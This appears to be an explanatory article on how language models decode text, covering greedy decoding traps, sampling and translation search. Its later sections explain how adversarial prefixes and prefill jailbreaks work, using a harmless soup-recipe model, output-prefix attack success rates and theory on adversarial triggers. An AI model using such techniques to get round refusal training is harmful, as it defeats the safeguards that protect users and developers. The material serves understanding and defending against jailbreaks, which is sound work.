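# Greedy decoding and adversarial prefixes: how a harmful continuation becomes a language model's most likely output

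## How does a language model choose its next word?

Greedy decoding is a method of producing text from a language model in which a program takes the most probable next word at every step and never goes back to an earlier one. An adversarial prefix is text containing words that an attacker chose in order to change what the model writes next. Companies train their chat models to refuse certain requests, but under greedy decoding a refusal appears only when refusing words are more probable at that point than complying ones. If an attacker's prefix makes the complying words more probable, the model produces the continuation that its developers trained it to avoid.

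### Tokens, scores and probabilities

A large language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text as input and outputs a probability for every token that could come next. A token is a word or part of a word from a fixed vocabulary. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (Aboulalaâ, 2026) gives the typical vocabulary size as ten thousand to a hundred thousand tokens. The prefix is all the text that the next token depends on.

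The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) illustrates four candidates for the next token after the prefix "So long and thanks for": "all" with probability 0.44, "the" with 0.33, "your" with 0.15 and "that" with 0.08. A real model would spread some probability over its whole vocabulary, but these four probabilities add up to 1, so the four words can be treated as a complete vocabulary.

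The network does not compute those probabilities directly. It first gives each token a score, called a logit, which can be any number, positive or negative. In Aboulalaâ's description, the network condenses the prefix into a list of some thousands of numbers and holds another list of the same length for each token. Multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results gives the token's score. A function called the softmax then turns the scores into probabilities:

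$$P(v \mid \text{prefix}) = \frac{e^{z_v}}{\sum_u e^{z_u}}$$

Here $z_v$ is the score of token $v$, and the sum runs over the vocabulary. Scores of 1.70, 1.42, 0.63 and 0 would give the four probabilities above. For "all", $e^{1.70}$ is 5.47, the four exponentials add up to 12.49, and 5.47 divided by 12.49 is 0.44. The probabilities depend only on the differences between scores, so adding 10 to every score doesn't change them.

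The exponential in this formula is never zero, so every token in the vocabulary keeps some positive probability, however unsuitable it is. This matters for safety because training can make a harmful continuation extremely improbable but cannot reduce its probability to zero.

To write more than one token, the program appends the token it has picked to the prefix and runs the network again. In Jurafsky and Martin's example, once "all" has joined the text, "the" leads the new distribution with 0.77. The probability of a whole answer is the product of these step-by-step probabilities, a rule known as the chain rule:

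$$P(w_1,\dots,w_T \mid \text{prefix}) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} P(w_t \mid \text{prefix}, w_1,\dots,w_{t-1})$$

So "all the" has a probability of 0.44 × 0.77, or about 0.34. Each factor depends on the whole prefix, which includes the tokens the model has just produced as well as the words a person typed.

An answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, which are nearly always below 1, so any particular long answer is improbable, even if it uses the most likely token at every step. If the most likely token had a probability of 0.44 at each of ten steps, the sequence of those ten tokens would have a probability of about one in 3,700.

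### Five ways of picking a token

The network outputs only probabilities. A separate step, called decoding, uses them to pick a token, and whoever runs the model can choose from several methods.

Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, here "all". It is deterministic, so the same model with the same input always gives the same output (*Foundations of Large Language Models*, 2025). It also chooses each token without accounting for later ones, so it can fall into a greedy trap, where the most likely next token leads away from the most likely complete answer.

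Sampling picks the next token at random according to the tokens' probabilities. Aboulalaâ compares it to throwing a dart at a line one unit long, cut into pieces whose lengths are those probabilities. The piece for "All" is the longest, but the dart lands elsewhere 56% of the time. Sampling token by token produces each whole answer with exactly the probability the model assigns it, whereas taking the most likely token at each step may not produce the most likely answer.

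Plain sampling is likely to draw an implausible token eventually because there are so many of them, even though each is very unlikely. Aboulalaâ supposes that implausible tokens together hold 3% of the probability at each step. The chance of never drawing one over 500 tokens is then about one in four million. A single implausible token can spoil the rest of the text, because everything after it depends on it.

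One remedy is to divide every score by a number T, called the temperature, before applying the softmax. This has the same effect as raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling. When T is below 1, the large probabilities grow and the small ones shrink, and as T approaches zero, sampling turns into greedy decoding. When T is above 1, the probabilities move closer together. At any positive temperature, every token still has some chance of being chosen.

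*The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman, Buys and colleagues, 2019) introduced top-p sampling, also called nucleus sampling, which does remove tokens from the list. The program adds up the probabilities, starting with the most probable token, and stops once the total reaches a threshold p. It then discards the remaining tokens and rescales the probabilities of those it kept. With p at 0.9, the running total in the example goes 0.44, 0.77, 0.92, so the program keeps three tokens and discards "that". The number of tokens kept changes from step to step, and it may be only one where the model gives a single token nearly all the probability. Top-k sampling, an older related method, always keeps a fixed number.

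Beam search keeps several partial answers at once. With a width of two, it keeps "all" and "the", extends each by every token in the vocabulary, multiplies the probabilities and keeps the two most probable pairs. A width of one is greedy decoding. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), beam search finds more probable texts than greedy decoding and suits tasks such as translation, which have more or less one correct output. It can still discard the beginning of the most probable answer. Holtzman and colleagues note that finding the most probable complete answer, called the mode, with certainty is not computationally feasible in general.

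The table shows how each method handles the four-token example. The numbers are the chance that each token comes next. Beam search has not chosen a token at this point, so the table shows which tokens it keeps.

| Method | all | the | your | that |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain sampling | 0.44 | 0.33 | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| Greedy decoding | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Temperature 0.5 | 0.58 | 0.33 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
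| Temperature 2 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| Top-p, p = 0.9 | 0.48 | 0.36 | 0.16 | 0 |
| Beam search, width 2 | kept | kept | dropped | dropped |

Holtzman and colleagues gave evidence for choosing the next word by a random draw instead of always taking the most probable one. They generated 5,000 passages of up to 200 tokens with GPT-2, a model that OpenAI released in 2019. Methods that favor high probability produced bland text that fell into repeating loops, while plain sampling produced text that became incoherent. They also found that each time a phrase recurs, the probability that it will recur again goes up, which sustains the loops. Current models may loop less than GPT-2, but the mechanism follows from the chain rule. It is a harmless example of text already in the prefix making more text of the same kind likely.

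Aboulalaâ reports that by 2026 beam search had disappeared from chat systems, which use sampling with a temperature and a top-p threshold. He says that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all set the temperature to 1.0 by default for programmers who use their models, and that several of the newest models can't be run at any other setting. The Chinese company DeepSeek publishes a temperature of 0.6 and a p of 0.95. So an outsider may be unable to request greedy decoding from a leading closed model. Anyone who runs an open-weight model, one whose parameters the developer has released for download, can still use it.

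### Log-loss

Products of many small numbers are awkward to handle, so researchers usually work with the log-loss, the negative natural logarithm of a probability. More likely text has a lower log-loss: "all", with a probability of 0.44, has a log-loss of 0.82, while "that", at 0.08, has a log-loss of 2.53. Logarithms turn products into sums, so the log-loss of "all the" is 0.82 for the first token plus 0.26 for the second. The total, 1.08, is the negative logarithm of 0.34.

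To train a model, its developers take a very large body of text, compute the log-loss of each token given the tokens before it, and adjust the parameters a little at a time to reduce the total. The earlier tokens always come from the real text, never from the model's own predictions.

### Training a model to refuse

A network trained only to continue text is a poor assistant, so developers train it further on instructions paired with suitable replies. To teach it to refuse, they add harmful requests paired with polite refusals and minimise the same log-loss over the mixture. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) cites a 2023 result by Bianchi and colleagues in which a model gave safe replies to about 95% of toxic prompts after training on a mixture with only about 5% refusals.

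Company policy determines which requests a model should refuse. OpenAI (2025) states in its public specification of model behavior that its models should follow users' and developers' instructions except in categories that require a refusal or a safe partial answer.

Another way to train the same behaviour is to reward replies that people prefer. Aboulalaâ gives the result in the standard formulation, where the ideal trained model multiplies each answer's original probability by a factor that grows with its reward, and then rescales the probabilities. This too reweights the answers without deleting any. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) compared training on example refusals, training on refusals with written reasoning, and a form of preference training, using three models with eight or nine billion parameters. The training method changed how the network computes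 a refusal, and none of the three methods achieved all of the researchers' goals: refusals that do not depend on a few fragile components, no loss of general ability, and behaviour that small edits can correct.

As a harmless example, suppose developers train a small chat model to refuse requests for soup recipes but help with everything else, and a user asks it how to make leek soup. Before this training, the first token of the reply was "Chop" with probability 0.60 and "Sorry" with probability 0.02. Afterwards, "Chop" has probability 0.01 and "Sorry" has 0.95. The log-loss of "Chop" has risen from 0.51 to 4.61, and that of "Sorry" has fallen from 3.91 to 0.05. Greedy decoding now always begins the reply with "Sorry", but plain sampling still begins it with "Chop" about once in a hundred tries.

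### Who writes which part of the prefix

The soup model's output depends on its whole prefix, to which several people may have contributed. An earlier version of OpenAI's specification (2024) sorts messages by role. Platform messages come from OpenAI, developer messages from whoever built the application, user messages from the person typing, and assistant messages from the model. The user often sees only part of the prefix. Jurafsky and Martin describe how the system prompt, a set of instructions that sets the model's task and tone, silently precedes whatever the user writes.

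OpenAI ranks these sources in what *Our approach to the Model Spec* calls the Chain of Command, a framework for deciding which instructions apply in a given situation. But the network receives all the messages as one sequence of tokens, with markers showing where each begins. Nothing in the softmax or the chain rule enforces the ranking or makes the network refuse, so it has to learn from training that a developer's instruction outranks a user's, just as it has to learn to refuse.

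The model is supposed to write the assistant's part of the sequence, but someone else can sometimes write the start of it. According to Anthropic's documentation for programmers, if the last message in a request has the assistant's role, the reply continues directly from that message. This is called prefill, and it has ordinary uses. For example, one of Jurafsky and Martin's templates asks whether a review is positive or negative, offers the choices P and N, and ends with the start of the assistant's answer, up to an open bracket. The next token is then very likely to be P or N. Someone can also use prefill to write an inserted opening, which is the start of a reply that the model would have refused to begin.

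The provider of a closed model decides whether users can prefill the start of the model's reply. According to Anthropic's documentation, models without prefill support return an error. A person running an open-weight model controls the entire prefix, including the start of the reply, and also chooses the decoding method.

### Three meanings of "local optimum"

Writers on these subjects use "local optimum" for three different things, and it is easy to slide from one to another.

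Greedy decoding picks the most probable token at each step, given the text before it. The resulting text is locally optimal, where "local" means one step at a time, but changing even one token can produce a more probable text. Suppose the most probable first token is A, with probability 0.5, and the most probable token after A is X, with probability 0.3. The two-token reply AX then has probability 0.15. If B has probability 0.4 as the first token and X follows it with probability 0.9, the reply BX has probability 0.36, but greedy decoding never reaches it because it picks A first.

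An attacker searches by varying the text in the prefix. *SafeDecoding* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024), a paper on defending models, describes the attacker as looking for the earlier text that maximises the probability of a continuation serving the attacker's goal. For the soup model, that would be the wording that makes the first words of a recipe as likely as possible. A search that changes a word or two at a time reaches a local optimum when no small change raises the probability further, though a very different wording might raise it much more.

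Training adjusts a model's parameters to reduce the log-loss over the training data. A local optimum is a setting of the parameters that no small adjustment improves, even though a different setting would give a lower loss. Aboulalaâ notes that training a large network is not guaranteed to reach the lowest possible loss. Greedy traps come instead from taking the most likely token at each step, so even a model that had learned the true probabilities of its language perfectly would still have them.

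## Why can the most likely next word lead away from the most likely answer?

Greedy decoding missed the reply BX in the example above because it compared single tokens instead of whole answers. A slightly larger example shows which other decoding methods avoid this error. Suppose a model always gives two-token answers, and the first token is A with probability 0.40, B with 0.35 or C with 0.25. After A, the model spreads its probability over many second tokens, and the most likely one has probability 0.30. After B, a single token has probability 0.90.

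| First token | Its probability | Best second token | Best complete answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.12 |
| B | 0.35 | 0.90 | 0.315 |
| C | 0.25 | at most 1 | at most 0.25 |

Greedy decoding picks A first and ends with an answer of probability 0.12, while the most likely answer beginning with B has probability 0.315. An answer beginning with C can have a probability of at most 0.25, even if its second token has probability 1. The mode therefore begins with B, and picking A first is a greedy trap.

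B's log-loss is 0.13 higher than A's at the first step (1.05 against 0.92) but 1.10 lower at the second (0.11 against 1.20). A greedy program can't take the second difference into account when it picks the first token, because it computes the second step's probabilities only for the token it has already picked.

Beam search with a width of two avoids this error because it keeps both A and B after the first step, and so finds the answer whose probability is 0.315. But it can fail if the example changes slightly. Suppose the best token after B has a probability of only 0.60, and one token is almost certain to follow C. The most likely answer now begins with C and has a probability of about 0.25. Beam search dropped C at the first step, so it returns B's best answer, which has a probability of 0.21. Greedy decoding still returns the answer with a probability of 0.12.

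In the original example, plain sampling returns the most likely answer in 31.5% of draws, so ten draws include it at least once about 98% of the time.

### When greedy decoding is certain to find the mode

If an answer has a probability above one half, greedy decoding always finds it. To prove this, write the answer as the tokens $y_1, \dots, y_T$, and let $q_t$ be the probability of $y_t$ given the prefix and the answer's earlier tokens. By the chain rule,

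$$P(y_1,\dots,y_T \mid \text{prefix}) = q_1 \times q_2 \times \cdots \times q_T > \tfrac{1}{2}$$

The whole product is above one half and no factor exceeds 1, so each $q_t$ must also be above one half. At the first step, all the other tokens together have a probability below one half, so $y_1$ is the most likely token and greedy decoding picks it. The same argument then applies to $y_2$ and every later token. Two answers can't both have a probability above one half, so this answer is also the mode.

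Long answers rarely have a probability above one half, the threshold above which greedy decoding is guaranteed to produce them. For a 100-token answer to exceed it, the geometric mean of its tokens' probabilities must be above 0.993. If no token has a probability above 0.9, any answer of seven or more tokens falls below one half. The guarantee therefore mostly covers short or formulaic replies, such as a yes or no, a name or a stock phrase. It also covers the opening of a longer reply. If the first five tokens together have a probability above one half, greedy decoding will produce them, so the threshold is useful to an attacker who wants a particular opening.

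When the greedy answer has a probability below one half, whether it is the mode depends on how the model distributes the remaining probability. For example, if greedy decoding picks two tokens with a probability of 0.6 each, its answer has a probability of 0.36. The other first tokens have a total probability of 0.4. If that 0.4 is spread over many answers, so that none reaches 0.36, greedy decoding finds the mode. If it all goes to a single answer, that answer is the mode, and greedy decoding misses it even though each token it picked had more than half the probability at its step.

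### A trap at any probability below one half

Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026) prove in *Why Self-Rewarding Works* that greedy decoding can miss a model's most probable answer at any probability below one half. They study training in which a model learns from its own answers, and the reward for an answer is the log of the probability the model gives it. They count the training as having failed on a prompt if the model's most probable answer has a probability of one half or less, and they justify this threshold by how greedy decoding behaves.

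Their construction starts with a chosen probability $p^*$ for the mode and a small positive number $\varepsilon$. At the first step, a trap token gets probability $p^* + \varepsilon$, the mode's first token gets $p^*$, and the other tokens share the rest. Once the mode's first token is in place, each of its later tokens is certain, so the whole answer has probability $p^*$. After the trap token, no second token may have a probability above

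$$\frac{p^* - 2\varepsilon}{p^* + \varepsilon}$$

Multiplying this cap by $p^* + \varepsilon$ gives $p^* - 2\varepsilon$, so no answer beginning with the trap token can have a higher probability than that. Greedy decoding takes the trap token and can no longer reach the mode. With $p^* = 0.35$ and $\varepsilon = 0.05$, the first-step probabilities are 0.40 for the trap, 0.35 for the mode's first token and 0.25 for everything else, as in the example with A, B and C. The cap is then 0.625, so no answer beginning with the trap token has a probability above $0.40 \times 0.625 = 0.25$.

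The first-step probabilities can't add up to more than 1, so $\varepsilon$ can be at most $1 - 2p^*$, which is zero when $p^* = 0.5$. The construction needs a positive $\varepsilon$, so it works only when $p^*$ is below 0.5, although Fu and colleagues state their result for probabilities up to and including 0.5. At exactly 0.5, greedy decoding can miss the mode only if a rival token also has probability 0.5 and the program picks it.

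The result shows only that greedy decoding fails for some models below the threshold. In their discussion, Fu and colleagues describe a model below it as "certain to output low-quality sequences" under greedy decoding, which doesn't follow. An answer with two tokens at 0.6 each has a probability of only 0.36, yet greedy decoding finds it, and it is the most likely answer if the remaining probability is spread thinly over many others. They also cite the result as ensuring reliable decoding above one half, but that follows from the chain-rule argument rather than from their construction.

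### Would it help to find the mode?

A better search could avoid greedy traps, but no known algorithm efficiently finds the most probable answer for every model and prompt. Huang, Block and colleagues (2024) show in *Self-Improvement in Language Models* that this problem is NP-hard in the worst case, although computing the probability of a given answer is easy. Programs therefore search approximately. Even if they could find the most probable answer, it might not be a good one.

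Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, tested this on machine translation, where they could find the mode exactly. Their program first uses beam search to get one complete translation. It then works through possible beginnings and drops any that is already less probable than the best complete translation so far, since adding tokens can only lower the probability. In the example above, a program that had found B's answer at 0.315 could discard C, which starts at 0.25, but would still have to check what follows A.

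They ran the search on 2,169 English sentences from a standard news test, using an English-to-German model. The table gives the results. Translation quality is measured by BLEU, which scores overlap with a human translation on a scale of 0 to 100.

| Method | Sentences where it missed the mode | Empty translations | BLEU |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Greedy decoding | 73.6% | 0% | 29.3 |
| Beam search, width 10 | 57.7% | 0% | 30.3 |
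| Exact search | 0% | 51.8% | 2.1 |

For more than half of the sentences, the model's most probable translation was empty, consisting only of the end-of-text token. Beam search with a beam of 100 still missed the most probable translation for 53.6% of sentences. Quality fell as the beam grew because the translations became too short.

An empty answer can be the most likely one because the chain rule multiplies the probabilities of all the tokens in an answer. A translation of 30 tokens with an average probability of 0.8 has a total probability of about 0.0012. An empty answer has only one factor, the probability of the end token at the first step, so it is more likely than the translation if that probability is 0.002. Greedy decoding avoids this result because it compares the end token only with other first tokens, and the most likely of those has a much higher probability. Longer translations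 multiply more factors, which is consistent with Stahlberg and Byrne's finding that the most likely translation was empty for almost all source sentences of more than 40 tokens.

Stahlberg and Byrne tried to fix this by ruling out short translations. When they required a translation to be at least a quarter as long as its source, many of the most likely translations were only slightly longer than the minimum. Dividing each translation's log-probability by its length brought the lengths back to normal, but exact search then scored 36.4 on a subset of the sentences, against 37.0 for ordinary beam search. Even with a larger and better model, the most likely translation was empty for 25.8% of sentences. They concluded that such systems need the right amount of search error to work, which they considered a serious fault in the models.

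Eikema and Aziz (2020), in *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?*, attribute much of the problem to searching for the mode, the single most likely translation. They trained models to translate between English and each of German, Nepali and Sinhala, in both directions, and drew 1,000 random translations of every test sentence. On text held out from the training data, the distinct translations covered an average of 16.4% to 57.8% of the total probability, depending on the language pair. On separate test sets, the Nepali and Sinhala models spread probability so widely that 1,000 draws covered less than 1% of it, and for most sentences no translation came up twice.

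When a model spreads its probability so thinly, we can infer little about the other translations from the most probable one. Eikema and Aziz found at least one empty translation among the 1,000 draws for 2.8% to 33.3% of test sentences, depending on the language pair. In those cases, the empty translation appeared only 1.2 times on average. The randomly drawn translations also matched the length and vocabulary of human translations better than beam search output did.

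The two findings are compatible. A good translator would almost never return an empty translation, so giving one even a probability of one in a thousand is a small error in the model. Searching for the mode makes the empty translation the output for half of the sentences. *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?* doesn't explain why models make that error. *Making the Most of your Model* (2024) agrees that the mode is a poor choice but examines what produces bad modes and whether mode-seeking methods can still be useful.

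Eikema and Aziz recommend a rule called minimum Bayes risk decoding. The program draws a set of random answers, compares each with all the others, and returns the one with the highest average similarity:

$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_{h} \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S} u(y^{(s)}, h)$$

Here $y^{(1)}, \dots, y^{(S)}$ are the random answers, $h$ is the one being scored, and $u$ measures similarity. An empty translation resembles none of the others, so it scores badly. With 30 draws per sentence, the rule averaged 28.8 across the six test sets on METEOR, another score for overlap with a human translation. Beam search averaged 28.6, and a single random draw averaged 22.4. The rule did better than beam search for the Nepali and Sinhala pairs taken together and worse for German.

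The example with A, B and C shows why similarity in meaning can matter more than the probability of one exact wording. Suppose a user asks for the capital of Australia. The answers beginning with A all name Canberra in different words, B's best answer is "Sydney", and the answers beginning with C name no city. The mode is "Sydney", at 0.315, which is wrong. The model gives a total probability of 0.40 to answers that name Canberra, and greedy decoding returns one of them, so the greedy trap does no harm here.

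Some evidence suggests that more probable answers are better on reasoning tasks. Huang and colleagues drew 50 answers to each question and kept the one with the highest probability under the model. Across six tasks and seven models, this was often more accurate than greedy decoding. On a set of mathematics problems, the small model Phi-3.5-Mini gave noticeably higher probabilities to correct answers than to wrong ones. Unlike exact search, their method can choose only among answers the model produced, and this difference probably matters. For example, an empty answer with a probability of one in a thousand would appear in only about 5% of such sets of 50.

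Earlier studies that Eikema and Aziz review also suggest that higher probability helps only up to a point. Zhang and colleagues (2020) compared texts of the same length and found that people's ratings rose with probability and then fell. Cohen and Beck (2019) found that very wide beams often return translations with an improbable beginning followed by an almost certain continuation, and that these translations are worse. B's answer in the example has the same pattern, so a search that finds a more probable text than greedy decoding does can return a worse one.

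### Repetition loops

GPT-2's repeating loops are another case in which very probable text is poor text. Holtzman and colleagues counted a passage as looping if it ended with a phrase of two or more tokens occurring at least three times in a row. Of the passages GPT-2 Large wrote, 73.66% looped under greedy decoding and 28.94% under beam search with a width of 16. The rate was 0.36% under top-p sampling with p at 0.95, and 0.28% for human writing.

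Each time a phrase repeats, another repetition becomes more likely, until every token in the phrase can become the most likely one at its position. Greedy decoding then can't leave the loop. Sampling can, because even if each new repetition had a probability of 0.95, fifty in a row would happen only about 8% of the time. Holtzman and colleagues found this rise in probability for the vast majority of the phrases they tested, whatever their length, including randomly generated ones. The model therefore seems to respond more to the repetition itself than to the phrase's meaning.

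A better search wouldn't remove the loops, because looping text is more probable under the model. Holtzman and colleagues measured this with perplexity, which is $e$ raised to the average log-loss per token. Greedy text had a perplexity of 1.50, equivalent to a typical token probability of 0.67, while human text had a perplexity of 12.38, equivalent to 0.08. They conjectured that people avoid stating the obvious, so human writing keeps moving to less predictable words. They also doubted that larger models with the same training objective would solve the problem.

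The training data seems to contribute too. Li, Lan and colleagues (2023), in *Repetition In Repetition Out*, found that loops in a model's output correlate strongly with repetition in its training data. When they reduced the model's attention to repeated words during training, it looped much less.

There is less evidence on newer models. *DharmaOCR* (2026), which presents small language models for reading text from document images, still treats loops as a practical problem and argues that decoding isn't the only cause. For larger models, the settings that developers recommend provide indirect evidence. Qwen3, a family of open-weight models from Alibaba, can write out its reasoning before answering. *DoubtLess* (2026) lists the recommended settings for this mode as a temperature of 0.6, a top-k of 20 and a top-p of 0.95, which means sampling rather than greedy decoding. This fits with a concern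 about loops but doesn't show how often greedy decoding would cause them.

### Reasoning that a different first token uncovers

A first token can also commit a model to giving an answer before it has generated any reasoning steps. Wang and Zhou (2024) studied this in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning without Prompting*, mainly using a version of PaLM-2 Large that had not been trained to follow instructions. For each question, they took the ten most probable first tokens and continued each one by greedy decoding, which produced ten answers.

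One question was whether the actor Nicolas Cage was born in an even or an odd year. Ordinary greedy decoding produced the wrong answer, odd, without first producing the year. Starting from the fourth most probable first token produced the year, 1964, and then the correct answer, even. Once the year was in the prefix, the model could use it to choose between "even" and "odd".

To choose among the program's ten answers, Wang and Zhou measured the gap in probability between the top two candidates for each token of the final answer, such as each digit of a number. In the Nicolas Cage example, the average gap was 0.117 for the greedy answer and 0.949 for the one that gave the year first. Picking the answer with the largest gap raised accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 34.8% to 63.2%.

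A less probable answer was often the better one. On the first 100 GSM8K problems, greedy decoding got 44% right. Choosing the most probable of the ten answers got only 37% right, while choosing by the lead got 72%. Length probably explains part of this, because a short guess, like an empty translation, multiplies fewer probabilities than several lines of working. Dividing the log-probability by the answer's length raised the 37% to 51%. Many of these cases therefore aren't greedy traps in the strict sense, since the correct answer wasn't necessarily the mode, even though the most probable first token led away from it.

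Ordinary sampling recovered much less of the hidden reasoning. Wang and Zhou drew ten random answers to each problem and took a majority vote, which brought PaLM-2 Large to 40.6%. The model gave so much probability to immediate answers that random draws seldom began any other way. Branching at a later word was less useful on these problems, because a wrong number already in the text made a correct continuation much less likely. The method could usually find a correct line of reasoning when a problem needed one or two steps, but it became less reliable at three or more.

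Later training removes part of this effect. For Mistral-7B, a small open-weight model, trying ten first tokens raised GSM8K accuracy by 15.2 percentage points before training on instructions and by 7.0 points after it. Wang and Zhou attribute the smaller gain to training examples that include written reasoning, which make the model more likely to write out its reasoning from the start. Current reasoning models write out their reasoning before answering, as *DoubtLess* describes, so they should gain less from a search over first tokens, though the 2024 experiments didn't include them.

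Changing the prompt can have a similar effect without any search. When Wang and Zhou added an instruction to reason step by step, PaLM-2 Large's accuracy on GSM8K with a single answer per question rose from 34.8% to 75.1%, though its parameters hadn't changed. They think such instructions mostly take reasoning the model could already produce and make it the most probable continuation.

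## How can added text make an unwanted continuation the most likely one?

An attacker's text changes which continuation is most likely without changing the model's parameters, just as Wang and Zhou's instruction to reason step by step does.

Suppose the developers of the soup model train it further. When a user asks for leek soup, it now opens with a refusal with probability 0.98 and with a compliant phrase with probability 0.001. The remaining 0.019 goes to other openings, such as a question to the user, and we can assume that none of these leads to a recipe. After a compliant opening the recipe follows with probability 0.9, and after a refusal with probability 0.0001. The total probability of the recipe is

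$$0.001 \times 0.9 + 0.98 \times 0.0001 = 0.000998$$

or about 0.1%. If someone else writes the compliant opening and the model continues from there, the probability is 0.9, about 900 times higher. No weight in the network has changed, and neither has the probability of the recipe after each kind of opening. The inserted opening simply skips the one step at which the model was likely to refuse.

A compliant opening followed by the recipe has a log-loss of 7.01, and 6.91 of that comes from the opening. In this example, training has made the opening very unlikely but has barely affected what comes after it, a pattern researchers call shallow alignment. If the recipe is one fixed text, greedy decoding is certain to write it once the opening is in place, because the recipe's probability of 0.9 is above one half.

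An attacker who can't write any of the reply has to instead add text to the request that raises the model's probability of starting its reply compliantly above 0.001.

### The margin

Under greedy decoding, a token's own probability matters less than its lead over the other candidates. For an unwanted token $u$ and a prefix $x$, define the margin as the log-probability of $u$ minus that of its best rival:

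$$m(x) = \ln P(u \mid x) - \max_{v \neq u} \ln P(v \mid x)$$

Both probabilities have the same softmax denominator, which cancels, so the margin also equals the difference between the two tokens' scores. Greedy decoding picks $u$ if the margin is positive and doesn't if it is negative.

If we treat each of the soup model's openings as a single token, the compliant opening's margin is ln 0.001 − ln 0.98, or −6.89. The table shows what happens if added text raises the compliant opening's score without changing the others.

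| Rise in score | Margin | Compliant opening | Refusal | Greedy decoding picks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | −6.89 | 0.1% | 98.0% | refusal |
| 2 | −4.89 | 0.7% | 97.4% | refusal |
| 4 | −2.89 | 5.2% | 93.0% | refusal |
| 6 | −0.89 | 28.8% | 69.9% | refusal |
| 6.8 | −0.09 | 47.3% | 51.7% | refusal |
| 7 | 0.11 | 52.3% | 46.8% | compliant opening |

The greedy output changes abruptly even though the probabilities change gradually. A tester who read only the model's greedy replies would see the same refusal in the first five rows, although the compliant opening had become more than 400 times as likely.

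Greedy decoding can choose the unwanted token even when its probability is below 50%. Suppose the model's refusals begin with three different words, which have probabilities of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.23. The most likely refusal opening now has a probability of 0.40 instead of 0.98, so the margin starts at −5.99. When the margin reaches zero, the compliant opening has a probability of 29% and the three refusal openings have a combined 70%. Any further rise makes greedy decoding comply, even while refusals still have most of the probability. In the Canberra example, a similar split helped the wrong answer become the mode.

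Real openings are several tokens long, and each token has its own margin. Greedy decoding produces the whole target opening only if every margin is positive when computed with the earlier tokens of the opening in the prefix.

### Text in the request and text in the reply

The same words can have very different effects depending on where they appear in the prefix. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) measured this on four chat models in *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Output Prefix Jailbreaks*. A jailbreak is a text or procedure that gets a model to do what its safety training was meant to prevent. For each harmful request, they prepared a short, readable phrase that sounded like the start of an answer. They put it either at the end of the user's request or at the start of the model's reply, so the two prefixes differed only in whether the phrase came before or after the marker that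 opens the model's turn. The models then continued by greedy decoding, once per request.

Llama-3-8B and GPT-3.5-Turbo gave an unauthorised reply to at most 2% of requests when the phrase was in the request. When the request told the model how to begin its reply, the rate was still only 3% or 4%. The next table gives the rates with no attack and with the phrase at the start of the reply, as judged by a trained classifier. The first figure in each pair is for MaliciousInstruct, a set of 100 harmful requests, and the second is for AdvBench, a set of 500.

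| Model | No attack | Phrase at the start of the reply |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 8%, 10% | 53%, 45% |
| Llama-2-13B-Chat | 7%, 9% | 55%, 46% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 0%, 0% | 48%, 52% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 0%, 0% | 2%, 2% |

Position alone raised the rate to about half on the three open-weight models. It made almost no difference on GPT-3.5-Turbo, which often refused straight after the inserted phrase. Wang and colleagues attribute this to a filter the company runs on requests. The service may also have treated the phrase as a finished message and begun a new one, in which case the model never continued from it. When Wang and colleagues also disguised the request, the rates on GPT-3.5-Turbo rose to 53% and 38%. Their chart of the effect of position shows these higher figures, and the corresponding 69% and 58% for Llama-3-8B, so it overstates the effect of position alone.

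The measured success rates also depend on the judge. For Llama-2-7B-Chat, the classifier gave 53% and 45%, while a simpler check that counts any reply without a stock refusal phrase as a success gave 100% and 99%. All four models are several generations old, so their rates are weak evidence of how often inserted openings work today.

The toy model suggests part of the reason position matters so much. A phrase in the request can only shift the probability of a compliant opening, and if the margin is still negative afterwards, greedy decoding still produces a refusal. But a phrase in the reply takes the place of that opening. The appendix to *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Output Prefix Jailbreaks* expresses this as an inequality, in which an unauthorised continuation is more likely given a compliant opening than it is overall. This holds whenever compliant openings lead to such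 continuations more often than other openings do, because the overall probability is an average over all openings.

Wang and colleagues also examined Llama-3-8B's attention weights, which determine how much each earlier token contributes to the current computation. The first layer gave the phrase almost the same weight in both positions. Each of the other 31 layers gave it more weight in the reply, from a little over twice as much to about forty times as much in the last layer. Wang and colleagues suggest that training has taught the model to discount harmful text from a user but not text in its own turn. The weights are consistent with that explanation but don't establish it, because a high weight shows where information came from, not whether it caused the compliance.

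### Is there always a text that works?

A success rate of 50% or 2% applies to one kind of added text, and a different text might do better. In 2019, before today's chat models, Wallace and colleagues introduced universal adversarial triggers. Each is a short sequence of tokens that pushes a model towards a chosen output when someone adds it to almost any input. Their existence raises the question of whether every model has such weak points or whether better training could remove them.

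Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, argue that training which only makes a behaviour rarer can't remove them. They treat the model as a mixture of two text generators, one badly behaved and one well behaved:

$$P = \alpha P_- + (1-\alpha) P_+$$

Here $P_-$ is the badly behaved component and $\alpha$ is its weight before any text is given. The mixture can be pictured as the result of learning from many sources of training data, some of them toxic. Safety training makes $\alpha$ small. For the soup model, $P_-$ would be a cook who shares every recipe and $P_+$ an assistant who never shares any.

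The mixture applies to whole texts, so the weights shift as the text grows. If the model has read a prompt $s$, Bayes' rule gives the new weight $w$ of the bad component:

$$\frac{w}{1-w} = \frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha} \times \frac{P_-(s)}{P_+(s)}$$

A prompt multiplies the odds on the bad component by the probability that component gives the prompt, divided by the probability the other component gives it. Text that the cook would be much more likely to write than the assistant therefore moves the whole model towards the cook.

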